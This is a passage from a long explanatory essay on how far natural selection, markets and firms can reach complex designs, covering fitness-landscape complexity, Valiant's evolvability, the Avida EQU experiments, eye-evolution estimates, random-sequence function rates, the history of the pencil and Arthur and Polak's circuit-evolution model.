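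Kaznatcheev's earlier *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a more general result for the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of a fixed number of other genes. When that number is two or more, finding a local peak is as hard as any problem in the class PLS. These are problems of finding a solution that no small change improves, where checking a solution and improving it are both quick. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every PLS problem in polynomial time. If they are right, no form of evolution can quickly reach even a local peak on every such landscape, including forms in which fitness sometimes falls.

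These are worst-case results. Srivastava and colleagues say nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature, let alone whether they are common, and warn against drawing conclusions about living populations from such simplified models. The time needed to reach a peak also depends heavily on how the interactions are structured. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that when the network of sign-epistatic interactions forms a tree, with no closed loops, any sequence of improvements ends at a local peak after a small number of moves.

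Organisms also don't need to reach a peak, only to do better than their rivals. A population on one of Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes can keep improving for as long as we could observe it, which he presents as a possible source of open-ended evolution. But someone who wanted the design at the peak couldn't rely on this process, because the population could improve for the age of the universe without producing it.

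Selection can also miss a target because a population gets stuck on a low peak. In the broad-peak model, selection can guide only a tiny share of sequences. Recent work finds that on the roughest kind of landscape, where neighbouring designs have unrelated fitness, about 53% of all long sequences with a four-letter alphabet have an uphill path to the average peak. But the areas from which different peaks can be reached overlap heavily, so a population at any one point may have uphill paths to many of them. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that neither the size of such an area nor the number of paths reliably indicates how often populations will arrive at a given peak.

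### Targets that partial success does not reveal

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant applies machine learning theory to this problem. He treats an organism as a rule for responding to its surroundings. For example, a cell might switch a gene on or off depending on which of 50 proteins are present. Fitness depends on how often the organism's rule agrees with an ideal rule across the conditions the organism meets. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variant rules, and selection favours those that perform noticeably better.

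Valiant calls a class of rules *evolvable* if, whichever rule in the class is the ideal, this process comes close to it with high probability and in polynomial time. The population size and the number of conditions each organism experiences must also be polynomial. The definition is demanding because the same process has to work for every target in the class.

One evolvable class consists of rules of the form "switch on if all the proteins on this list are present", provided each protein is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others. Suppose the ideal list is A and B. A cell that responds to A alone is wrong a quarter of the time, when A is present without B, and adding B to its list removes those errors. A cell that requires A, B and C is wrong an eighth of the time, when A and B are present without C, and dropping C removes those errors. Because a partly correct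 list gives higher fitness than a worse one, selection can improve the list step by step.

Parity rules, which switch the cell on if an odd number of the listed proteins are present, do not evolve under the same conditions. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all combinations of proteins, so a list with 19 of 20 proteins right does no better than a coin toss. Other kinds of rule don't help either, because with 50 proteins there are about 10^15 possible parity rules, and no single rule of any kind can agree with more than 10,000 of them over 50.5% of the time. The target itself produces the flat landscape that Chatterjee and his colleagues assumed.

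An engineer could easily find the correct parity rule from individual records of conditions and ideal responses. Each record gives one equation, and about 60 random records would almost certainly be enough to solve for the whole list. Selection can't use the records this way because it responds only to an organism's overall performance. In learning theory, an algorithm restricted to approximate averages over many examples uses *statistical queries*. Valiant showed that anything evolvable in his sense is also learnable by statistical queries, and parity is the standard example of something that can't be learned that way. Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those an algorithm can learn using only how closely its guesses correlate with the ideal.

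### How many bits can selection gain in a generation?

Even when every improvement is visible, selection gains information only through differences in survival and reproduction. If each couple has four children and two survive to reproduce, selection removes half the children, and choosing the better half of a group provides one bit of information.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), Robert Worden argued on similar grounds that the genetic information expressed in an organism can grow by at most a few bits per generation. For any one part of the organism, such as the brain, he put the usual limit at a small fraction of a bit per generation. He concluded that the design of the human brain can differ from the chimpanzee brain's by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic information.

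The physicist David MacKay reached a different answer for species that reproduce sexually. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), he considers a genome of L genes, each either good or bad, in which fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If all new variation comes from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain a number of bits proportional to the square root of L. If a fraction f of the genes are good, the average number of good genes rises in each generation by about

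0.62 × √(L f(1 − f)).

If half of a genome's 10,000 genes are good, selection adds 31 good genes per generation. By the same formula, nearly all the genes become good in about 250 generations. Specifying one of the 2^10,000 possible genomes takes 10,000 bits, so the average gain is about 40 bits per generation.

The limit of one bit for choosing the better half is compatible with the 10,000 bits because the two figures use different baselines. The one bit compares the survivors with all the children of their own generation, whereas the 10,000 bits compare the final genome with a random one. Small shifts in the same direction quickly become very improbable by the second measure. After ten generations, the average genome in MacKay's model has about 5,312 good genes, and a random genome would do as well about once in 4 billion draws. Ten rounds of selection at one bit each have therefore produced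 a genome that measures 32 bits against a random one. Recombination matters because it keeps putting good genes from different survivors together in new combinations, which gives the next round more variation to select from.

MacKay's result shows that one bit per generation is not a general limit, but his model is favourable to selection. Like Wilf and Ewens's model, it leaves out epistasis, and it assumes that the population already contains good versions of all the genes. Recombination can bring those versions together quickly, but it cannot supply one that no member of the population carries. If genes helped only in particular combinations, recombination would also break up combinations that already worked.

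## What do experiments show about selection building complex designs?

MacKay's result, like the earlier ones, holds for an assumed landscape. Wilke wanted evidence from real organisms about which assumptions are right, and experiments now supply some of it. But the most widely quoted figure for a complex organ comes from a calculation, which people often mistake for a computer simulation.

### A few hundred thousand years for an eye

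*A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (Nilsson and Pelger, 1994) calculates how many generations it would take to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue into a camera-type eye, which uses a lens to focus an image. The patch starts with a protective layer on top, receptor cells in the middle and dark pigment underneath. It deepens into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms there as proteins become more concentrated. Selection favours any change that lets the eye pick up more spatial detail.

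Nilsson and Pelger divided the transformation into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density. It takes about 1,830 of these, which compound to a total change of roughly 80-million-fold. To convert steps into generations, they used a standard formula for how fast a trait responds to selection:

change per generation = h² × i × V

Here h² is heritability, the share of the variation among individuals that parents pass on, which they set at one half. V is the standard deviation of the trait as a fraction of its average, and i is how far the average of the animals that breed exceeds the population average, in standard deviations. They set both V and i at 0.01. The trait then changes by 0.005% per generation, so each 1% step takes about 200 generations and the whole sequence takes about 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than half a million years.

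The conclusion would change little even if the inputs were badly wrong. If selection were ten times weaker, the eye would take 3.6 million generations to evolve, which is still short compared with the history of animals. If the total change were a hundred times larger, the eye would need only about 92,000 more generations, because the changes compound.

But the calculation assumes that selection favours every step. Optics can show that a slightly deeper cup forms a slightly better image, but not that the animal leaves more offspring. Nilsson (2009) explains in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* that selection acts on eyes only through the behaviour they guide, so a sharper image doesn't help an animal that can't respond to it. Chang, Abalusi and colleagues re-ran the model in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, and their preliminary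 results support the original estimate. They caution that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye, without the nerve circuits that process the image. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* adds that real eyes may not have followed the model's single gradual path.

The assumption of smooth change also suits an eye's shape better than its chemistry. Nilsson points out that many genes affect an organ's shape, so it varies almost continuously between individuals and selection can adjust it very precisely. Proteins change in separate jumps, most of which are neutral or harmful, so much more depends on which mutations happen to occur. The 1994 calculation begins with working receptor cells, so it skips the part where chance matters most.

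### Programs that evolve a logic function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), could observe every step because their organisms were computer programs. In their software, Avida, programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and for the energy to run. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Every population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could only reproduce.

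A program received extra energy, and so ran faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of binary digits. The hardest was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only built-in logic operation was "not both", and a program had to combine at least five of these to perform EQU. Harder functions brought larger rewards, from a doubling of speed for the simplest to a 32-fold increase for EQU.

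The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more designs, averaging about 21 million each, compared with 12 million when every function was rewarded. Zero successes in 50 populations doesn't mean that EQU is impossible to reach this way, since a true success rate of 6% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. But the true rate is clearly much lower than 46%.

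The researchers chose EQU as a target in advance and gave it the largest reward in every version of the experiment. Rewarding it was not enough without stepping stones. Even with all the stepping stones in place, fewer than half the populations reached EQU in the time allowed, so the process wasn't reliable.

None of the eight simpler functions was an essential stepping stone, since each was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU. The lineages leading to EQU took between 51 and 721 steps, although 16 mutations could in principle have produced it from the ancestor.

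Not every step on these routes raised fitness. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, 45 of the 111 steps to EQU raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The second-to-last step destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. EQU depended on this harmful mutation, because when the researchers reversed it in the program that had just gained EQU, the program lost EQU.

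### Parts that are useless alone

Critics of evolution often argue that an organ such as the eye is *irreducibly complex*, meaning that it stops working if any one part is missing. They conclude that selection had no simpler working version to build on.

The first EQU program in that closely studied population fits the description, because it had 60 instructions and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The program evolved because most of its parts already had other uses. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also needed for simpler functions, and all but one of those that had arisen by mutation were in place before any program in the lineage performed EQU. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a blog post on The Panda's Thumb, used the experiment to answer the critics.

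The experiment rewarded simpler functions as well as EQU, which could be seen as biasing the result. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved without them. This answers the claim that a system whose parts all depend on one another cannot evolve step by step. It doesn't show that any particular organ had useful simpler stages, which would take evidence about that organ.

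Some of that evidence for eyes comes from their proteins. Nilsson describes lens proteins that also help cells cope with stress. The light-detecting proteins in animal eyes, called opsins, belong to a family of proteins that mostly detect chemicals. An opsin holds a small molecule made from vitamin A and sends a signal when light changes that molecule's shape, so opsins may have begun as chemical detectors.

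Whole organs can change function as well. Peliti retells an account of how lungs began in freshwater fish that lived in stagnant pools. The fish swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured pouches in the wall, which evolved into lungs.

Reuse also leaves awkward designs. In fish, a nerve to the gills passes behind a nearby artery. In mammals, the corresponding nerve runs to the larynx but still loops around a vessel near the heart, a detour of about 15 feet in a giraffe. An engineer would have moved the nerve, but selection could only lengthen it a little at a time as necks grew.

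A part with two jobs is harder to improve, because a mutation that helps with one may spoil the other. Gene duplication, the starting point of Chatterjee and colleagues' regeneration process, can ease this conflict by letting each copy specialise. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025) describes an experiment in which *E. coli* bacteria with either one or exactly two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein went through several rounds of mutation and selection for a new colour. The bacteria with two copies tolerated more mutations, became more varied and assembled key combinations of beneficial mutations earlier. But they didn't evolve the new colour any faster, possibly because harmful mutations soon disabled one copy.

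A disabled copy of a gene can sometimes be useful. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes how researchers reconstructed an ancient hormone receptor as it was before its gene duplicated. One of the later copies lost the ability to respond to hormones but still attached to DNA. It interfered with the other copy and so came to regulate it.

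### Waiting for two mutations

A more precise version of the objection concerns new functions that require two mutations, neither of which helps alone. In 2004, the biochemist Michael Behe and the physicist David Snoke modelled proteins that need several such changes and concluded that evolving them would take very large populations or very long times. The geneticist Michael Lynch replied in 2005 that this conclusion depended on unrealistic assumptions, and that populations of moderate size could evolve such proteins much faster.

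Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, give a simple formula for the case where the first mutation is harmful. Suppose it arises at rate µ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s. Its descendants last about 1/s generations before selection removes them, and during that time the second mutation arises at rate µ₂. Successful pairs therefore appear at a rate of about

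µ₁µ₂/s,

compared with µ₁ for a single favourable mutation.

Avida's digital organisms have a mutation rate of 0.0025 per instruction. If the first mutation halves fitness, about one successful pair arises for every 200 single mutations. At a mutation rate of one in a billion, one would arise for every 500 million. Barton and Zuidema conclude that most real organisms would rarely cross a fitness valley as the digital ones did. They note some biological exceptions, such as RNA molecules that fold by pairing bases, where a change to one base is often followed by a matching change to its partner.

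A harmless first mutation can persist longer than a harmful one. Durrett and Schmidt calculated how long a specified pair of mutations would take to appear in fruit flies. The first mutation disables the control of a gene, and the second restores it. *Evolution of Complexity. Molecular Aspects of Preassembly* reports their result as 9 million years, or 400,000 years if the second mutation is mildly advantageous. It cites these figures as evidence that evolution in tiny steps is extremely slow, and adds that a third specified mutation would be even less likely.

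The waits are long partly because the calculation is for two mutations specified in advance. If a thousand different pairs would work equally well, and each arises independently at the same rate, the wait for the first of them falls from 9 million years to 9,000. So the calculation is a good guide to the wait for one particular pair, but the wait for any useful pair depends on how many there are.

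The supply of mutations can also change. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which *E. coli* first built up mutations that had no effect on a yellow fluorescent protein. When the researchers then selected for green, these bacteria adapted faster than populations without the hidden mutations. In an experiment Barnett and colleagues published in 2025, *Pseudomonas* bacteria had to keep switching between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene that mutated very easily, which let it switch quickly. A waiting-time calculation with a fixed mutation rate would not account for this.

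### How often random sequences already work

Researchers can estimate the number of useful alternatives by making random sequences and testing them. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, started with 6 trillion random proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids, and selected those that bound to ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Each protein was attached to the RNA that encoded it, so the researchers could read its sequence afterwards. They found four new ATP-binding proteins.

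In ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*, Szostak puts the frequency of binders at about one in 10^11. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* (2025) puts it at one in 10^12, which is close to the result of dividing the 6 trillion by four. Szostak's higher figure would make sense if the procedure missed most of the binders. Either way, the target is far wider than a single sequence. Specifying one chain of 80 amino acids takes about 346 bits, whereas a frequency of one in 10^11 corresponds to about 37 bits.

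| Function | Share of random sequences that have it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Protein that binds ATP | 1 in 10^11 to 10^12 | 37 to 40 |
| RNA that speeds up certain reactions | 1 in 10^12 to 10^13 (calculated) | 40 to 43 |
| Short protein that blocks uptake of an antibiotic | 1 in 10^8 | 27 |
| DNA that switches on a bacterial gene | About 1 in 10 | 3 |

*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026) calculates that a typical pool of 10^15 random RNAs would contain between 100 and 1,000 working copies of a known ribozyme. The calculation is based on which bases and pairings such ribozymes need.

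*A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* argues that the protein results cover only easy functions. Many proteins can stick to a molecule, but an enzyme has to hold its target in exactly the right position, and the article says no random library has produced one. A 2024 experiment, *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase*, did find a new enzyme in a library, but the library's proteins had been designed with some of the structure that random chains usually lack.

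Selection might supply that structure too. In a 2025 computer study, *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences*, populations of 100 random protein chains mutated until one had a stable predicted shape. But a protein can have a stable shape without doing anything useful, so the study doesn't settle the sceptics' point about enzymes.

Switching on a gene is much easier. A *promoter* is a stretch of DNA where a cell's machinery attaches to begin reading a gene. In *Random sequences rapidly evolve into de novo promoters*, Yona, Alm and Gore (2018) replaced the promoter of the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose with 103 random DNA letters. They made strains with 40 different random sequences and grew most of the strains where digesting lactose would be an advantage.

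Four of the 40 sequences worked as promoters without any change. Another 23 needed a single mutation within the random stretch. Five strains gained a mutation just outside it, six moved an existing promoter into position, and two never became able to use lactose. The first three strains tested all succeeded in under 100 generations. The typical new promoter drove the genes at about half the strength of the original.

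However, random DNA may give too favourable a picture of a real genome. Fuqua and Wagner (2026), in *De novo promoters emerge more readily from random DNA than from genomic DNA*, tested 17,129 random sequences and found that about 13% of those with a balanced mix of letters were promoters. They then made over half a million mutants of 60 random sequences and 225 pieces of the *E. coli* genome, none of which were promoters. For the typical random sequence, 9.2% of the mutants were promoters, compared with 2.9% for the typical piece of genome.

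Fuqua and Wagner suggest that selection has made the genome resistant to accidental promoters, which could interfere with genes or switch them on at the wrong time. The evolutionary history of a cell's sequences can thus make a new function harder to reach. Even so, 2.9% is a high success rate for random mutation.

Other researchers have measured the fitness landscape around an existing gene. Li and colleagues describe a study that tested over 260,000 versions of an *E. coli* enzyme involved in antibiotic resistance. The landscape had many local peaks, but many uphill paths still led to the highest one. They warn that such landscapes apply only to the organism and conditions tested, because changing the drug dose or temperature can move the peaks.

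### From possible paths to actual times

Few of these results measure how long anything takes to evolve. The lactose experiment measured this in living bacteria, but for a function that was usually one mutation away. Lenski and colleagues timed the evolution of a much more complex function, EQU. Each of their runs lasted long enough for nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor, and in the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared about a quarter of the way through. Nobody can convert that into years for an animal, because the mutation rate and the rewards are specific to Avida.

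The fraction of random sequences that work measures the width of a target. It directly gives the time a blind search would take, about 100 billion trials for a protein that binds ATP, but a population that starts from an existing protein could need far more or far fewer. The eye calculation gives a time by assuming that a path favoured by selection exists. The lens proteins and the opsins are evidence that parts were available, but not of how long it took to assemble them. Of the studies here, only the Avida experiment timed the whole construction of a function from dozens of interdependent parts, and under its most helpful conditions 27 of the 50 populations had not evolved the function when the experiment ended.

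## How did an economy come to make the pencil?

A pencil is far simpler than an eye, but making one takes an enormous number of people. Leonard Read, who founded an American free-market group called the Foundation for Economic Education, set out to trace them in his essay *I, Pencil* (1958). The essay is the life story of a Mongol 482, a yellow pencil made by the Eberhard Faber company. Its cedar grew in California and Oregon, its graphite came from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), and its eraser contained pumice from Italy. Read also included the people who made the loggers' saws, grew their coffee and kept the lighthouses that the graphite ships passed.

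He concluded that no single person knows how to make a pencil, and that nobody directs the millions of people who help make one. These two claims are easy to confuse.

The claim that no single person knows how to make a pencil is true only if "make" includes everything back to the ore and the trees. By that standard, nobody knows how to make a bucket either. Leonard Read went further and counted a Brazilian coffee picker among a pencil's makers, a position he stood by although he expected readers to find it extreme. But a manufacturer who can buy graphite, clay and cedar knows how to turn them into pencils, and small workshops did so for centuries.

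The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because people often direct work they couldn't do themselves. A builder can run a building site without knowing how to make glass. Read is right that nobody ran the pencil's whole supply chain, but many people ran parts of it. He describes a factory with $4 million worth of buildings and machinery, where one machine cuts eight grooves in each slat of cedar and another lays the leads. Somebody chose those machines, the recipe for the lead and the six coats of lacquer. The people running the factory knew exactly what they were trying to make, even if a logger didn't know or care that a tree would become pencils.

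A short commentary from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, compares the pencil's origins with Darwin's account of living things, as two examples of useful order that nobody designed. The comparison fits the network of suppliers better than it fits the pencil itself, which people designed.

### What a price leaves out

If nobody directs the suppliers, they need some way to adjust to one another when circumstances change. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that much of the knowledge they need is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. A central office couldn't easily collect these facts in the form of statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter.

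Hayek's answer was the price system. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, other users should use less. They don't need to know what happened, because the price rises in either case and gives them a reason to economise.

We can follow a similar change through the market for graphite, using invented figures. Suppose there are four uses, each taking 100 tons a year, and mines in Ceylon supply all 400 tons at $200 a ton. For each use, there is a price above which the buyer would switch to something else:

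| Use | Highest price the buyer would pay per ton | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Crucibles for melting metal | $500 | Clay crucibles that crack sooner |
| Good pencils | $400 | A blend with cheaper graphite |
| Cheap pencils | $250 | Coarse, impure graphite |
| Stove polish | $220 | Soot |

A disused mine elsewhere could also produce 100 tons a year at a cost of $240 a ton, but its owner keeps it shut while the price is $200.

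Now a flood halves the output from Ceylon. At $200 a ton, buyers still want 400 tons but sellers have only 200, so buyers bid the price up. Above $220, the polish maker switches to soot, and the remaining buyers want 300 tons. Above $240, the owner of the disused mine reopens it, bringing the supply to 300 tons. The price settles between $240 and $250.

Someone who knew every figure in the example would have made the same choices, because the reopened mine digs graphite for $240 a ton and every remaining use is worth at least $250. Yet the polish maker didn't need to know about the flood, or the mine owner who wanted the graphite. Printers' ink contains soot, so ink makers may now have to pay a little more for it. People who buy pencils will hardly notice. If a ton of graphite fills a million leads, a rise of $50 a ton adds five-thousandths of a cent to the cost of each pencil.

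Changes in demand travel the other way. According to the forum essay *A market is a neural network*, when customers spend more on a product, its makers buy more inputs, and the extra money passes back through the supply chain to the mines.

Hayek didn't expect these adjustments to be perfect, and he thought they worked less well when prices were slow to move. My example also has only one good, and showing that thousands of connected prices will settle is much harder. "Worth" here means what a buyer will pay, so a poor school's need for pencils may count for less than a rich household's wish for a shiny stove.

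Hayek thought that a market economy was planned, because he called all economic activity planning. He asked whether one authority or many separate people should do the planning.

In the graphite example, everyone's plans rely on products and methods that somebody already knows. A French pencil maker cut off from English graphite in 1794 could tell from its price that a substitute would be valuable, but he could not have learned from any price to bake powdered graphite with clay. Coordinating production involves searching for ways to divide known materials between known uses, while inventing a product involves searching among designs, including untried ones.

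### Who designed the pencil?

The first step toward the pencil was a lucky discovery. According to tradition, a storm in Borrowdale, in the north of England, uprooted an oak and exposed a vein of unusually pure graphite, which shepherds used to mark their sheep. *The Point of the Pencil* (1990), a Los Angeles Times review of Henry Petroski's history of the pencil, dates the storm to 1586. The graphite must have been discovered earlier, because in 1565 the Swiss naturalist Konrad Gesner described a pencil containing "English antimony", a name for this graphite. Petroski, writing in American Scientist, dates the accidental discovery to the middle of the 16th century.

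Graphite makes a bold mark but dirties the hand. Surveyors and artists wrapped sticks of it in string or sheepskin, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), and Gesner's pencil had a wooden case. Invention & Technology's *The Pencil*, which draws on Petroski's book, says that by the 1700s most makers were gluing a stick of graphite into a grooved strip of wood and covering it with a glued slat. Read's factory still used a version of this method. Nobody knows who made most of these improvements, but people presumably made them on purpose, to keep their hands clean and the graphite from breaking. Each version was also useful on its own, so this stage resembles cumulative selection.

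For centuries, Borrowdale was the only large source of graphite pure enough to write with on its own. German craftsmen ground up poorer graphite, sifted out impurities and heated the powder with sulphur to make a paste for leads. These leads were clearly worse than English ones, but people bought them because even a bad pencil was handier than a quill and a pot of ink. Their sales supported making leads from powder long before anyone could do it well.

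The war between Britain and France that began in 1793 cut off France's supply of English graphite. Lazare Carnot, the minister of war, asked the engineer Nicolas-Jacques Conté to find a substitute. After only days of experiment, Conté succeeded by grinding up low-quality graphite, mixing it with wet clay, shaping the mixture into rods and baking them. The new leads weren't quite as good as English graphite, but makers could vary their hardness by changing the amount of clay, and artists and draughtsmen valued that choice.

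Carnot's commission is the clearest case of a chosen target in the pencil's history, since he specified what he wanted before Conté began looking. It also complicates the moral Read drew from the pencil, which was to leave creative people alone and trust the market. The lead in Read's pencil was a clay and graphite mixture of the kind Conté had developed for a government ministry. But Read was writing about production, and one commission doesn't show that governments are good at inventing things.

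Conté may not have been the first to discover his process. History of Information's *Nicholas Jacques Conté Invents Modern Pencil Lead* dates Conté's work to 1795 and Joseph Hardtmuth's discovery of the same process in Austria to 1790.

The American story also began with luck. According to Invention & Technology's *H. D. Thoreau, Engineer*, an uncle of the writer Henry David Thoreau came across graphite in New Hampshire in 1821 and decided to go into the pencil business. American makers at the time mixed graphite with wax and glue, which made greasy, gritty leads. In the 1830s Thoreau searched libraries for European methods and apparently found no useful description of Conté's, but he still learned to mix graphite with clay. He then built a mill that separated the finest dust from the coarser grains. Unlike Conté, he could know that the problem had a solution, because good European pencils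 were already on sale.

The attached eraser was also deliberate, but a smaller step. In 1858 Hymen Lipman patented a pencil with lead along most of its length and a strip of rubber glued into the other end, so that the owner could sharpen either end. Joseph Reckendorfer patented a version with a wider head for a larger eraser in 1862, and later sued the pencil maker Faber for infringing both patents.

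The courts had to decide whether Lipman and Reckendorfer had invented anything. In *Reckendorfer v. Faber* (1874), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York pointed to earlier inventions already in public use and refused to give Lipman a broad claim to the combined pencil and eraser. The U.S. Supreme Court, in a decision of the same name, went further and held that the idea itself could not be patented. The lead still wrote and the rubber still erased as before, so joining them was like putting a hammer and a screwdriver at opposite ends of one stick. But an improvement too slight for a patent may still be worth having. Lipman had pointed out that an attached eraser was harder to lose, and Read's pencil had one a century later, held in place by a brass band.

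Well-meant pencil designs did not always sell. One Victorian pencil had an ivory mouthpiece for people who chewed their pencils, but they preferred to chew the wood.

### Selection among firms

The ivory mouthpiece failed because too few people wanted it, and a firm that makes too many such mistakes may fail too. Several economists have compared this weeding out to natural selection.

In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that surviving firms could look well managed even if their owners had acted at random. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving would be on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit stay in business, whether or not it is the largest profit possible.

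Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that firms that come close to maximising profit tend to prosper while others lose resources, so economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers believe they are doing. But selection can only favour the best firms that exist, which may be far from the best possible. Conditions must also stay the same long enough for the better firms to win.

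Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed a more detailed comparison in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, the closest thing a firm has to genes is its routines, such as its regular ways of making things, setting prices and hiring people. Profitable firms grow, so their routines come to govern more of the industry. Firms that do badly look for better routines or copy those of other firms.

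One large difference from animal evolution is that pencil makers can copy each other. A pencil maker can buy a rival's pencil and take it apart, whereas a slow rabbit can't copy a faster one's legs. In 1890 the Austrian firm L. & C. Hardtmuth painted its expensive new Koh-I-Noor pencil yellow. The pencil was a success at the 1893 Chicago exposition, and within a few years competitors were selling yellow pencils with names such as Mongol and Mikado. The paint didn't make the pencils write any better, but people who imitate a success often copy whatever comes with it. Read's Mongol 482 was yellow, and so are about three quarters of pencils today, according to Invention & Technology.

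People can also reject a design before it reaches the market. The philosopher Karl Popper said that scientists try to let their false theories die in their place, and engineers can do the same with sketches and test pieces. A bad mixture used up some of Conté's clay and graphite, but it might have bankrupted a pencil maker who chose recipes blindly and tested them only by selling the pencils.

In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor objects to treating markets as a special case of evolution, because evolutionary theory is about things that replicate and economics is about agents that trade. The objection is fair about invention. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, but Conté chose his next mixture because he thought it might work.

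### A slow test and faster plans

Firms also lack the accurate reproduction that biological selection depends on. Gwern Branwen makes this point in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, while accepting that companies vary and that the market selects among them. A bacterium copies itself almost exactly, but when a successful company sets up a new division, the division may lack whatever made the company successful. Gwern argues that if the best companies could clone themselves, their descendants would have taken over whole industries. Instead, large differences in efficiency between companies persist for years.

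This is a serious problem for Friedman's claim but a smaller one for Nelson and Winter's, because a method can spread even when no firm reproduces. The Thoreaus learned some of their pencil-making techniques from Joseph Dixon, a printer who made graphite crucibles. Dixon gave up pencils for a time after hearing that they would need foreign labels to sell in Boston. He later patented a fast machine for shaping the wooden cases, and in the 1870s his company opened a factory that could make 80,000 pencils a day.

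Survival is also a poor guide to which decisions were good. Gwern imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions over many years and receive one bit of information at the end. They can't tell whether they hired the wrong accountant, opened in the wrong city or were just unlucky. Comparing thousands of firms would eventually show which decisions tended to help, but very slowly and at great expense.

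Gwern describes a solution with two levels. Inside a firm, managers plan with quick measures such as costs, sales forecasts or daily users. Uber, for example, uses past demand to predict where it will need drivers. These measures allow quick corrections but can be misleading, since a company may gain users every month and lose money on each of them. Outside the firm, profit and bankruptcy provide a slower test, and a company that relies on a bad measure for long enough usually runs out of money. The American retailer Sears took decades to decline. In practice the two levels overlap, because managers can see profits and losses in their accounts long before bankruptcy, often for each product.

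Researchers at the AI company DeepMind used the same arrangement to train 30 programs to play capture the flag in teams. During each game, the programs learned from points, which were frequent but unreliable because a program could score many while its team lost. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced programs that won too rarely with altered copies of better ones. Gwern uses the experiment as a model for companies, but companies, unlike these programs, can't be copied accurately.

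The economist Herbert Simon, whom Gwern quotes, imagined a visitor from Mars looking at Earth through a telescope that shows organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green, because most people work inside organisations, where managers tell them what to do. *I, Pencil* follows the transactions between firms, but much of the planning that went into the Mongol 482 took place inside those firms.

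### Circuits made from circuits

Managers and inventors can only combine parts that already exist, so what they can invent depends on what earlier people found useful enough to keep. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) simulates this process. This Arthur is the economist W. Brian Arthur, not the Arthur who analysed the combination lock. The inventions in the model are logic circuits, which turn a pattern of 0s and 1s on their input wires into another pattern on their output wires.

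The program starts with a single component, the NAND gate, which performs the same "not both" operation that Avida's programs began with. It also has a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. At each step, the program wires together up to 12 existing components at random and checks the result against the list. It keeps a circuit that meets some need better than the existing ones, or does the same job with fewer parts. That circuit can then be a component in later ones.

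The program can keep a circuit that meets a need imperfectly. In one run, it kept a circuit that added two 2-digit binary numbers but got the lowest digit of the answer wrong. It later made a correct adder by attaching a few parts that fixed the error.

When the list of needs was long and varied, the most complex circuits that appeared within 250,000 steps included one that added 4-digit binary numbers. Arthur and Polak then cut the list to needs they thought would help in building adders, and a circuit that added 8-digit binary numbers appeared within 64,000 steps.

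An 8-bit adder has 16 input wires and 9 output wires. Sixteen wires can carry 2^16, or 65,536, different patterns, and for each of them a circuit must give one of 2^9 possible outputs. The number of possible functions is therefore

(2^9)^65,536 = 2^589,824 ≈ 10^177,554.7.

Only one of these functions is correct addition. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur says that writing the number out would fill nearly half the pages of his book.

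That figure overstates how narrow the program's target was, because it counts functions and the program was wiring up components. An engineer can build an 8-bit adder from 72 NAND gates, nine for each pair of digits. There are fewer than 10^300 ways to wire up that many gates, and at least one of them works, so the adder's share of the space is at least one in 10^300. That is still too small for blind search to find, but it is far larger than one in 10^177,554.

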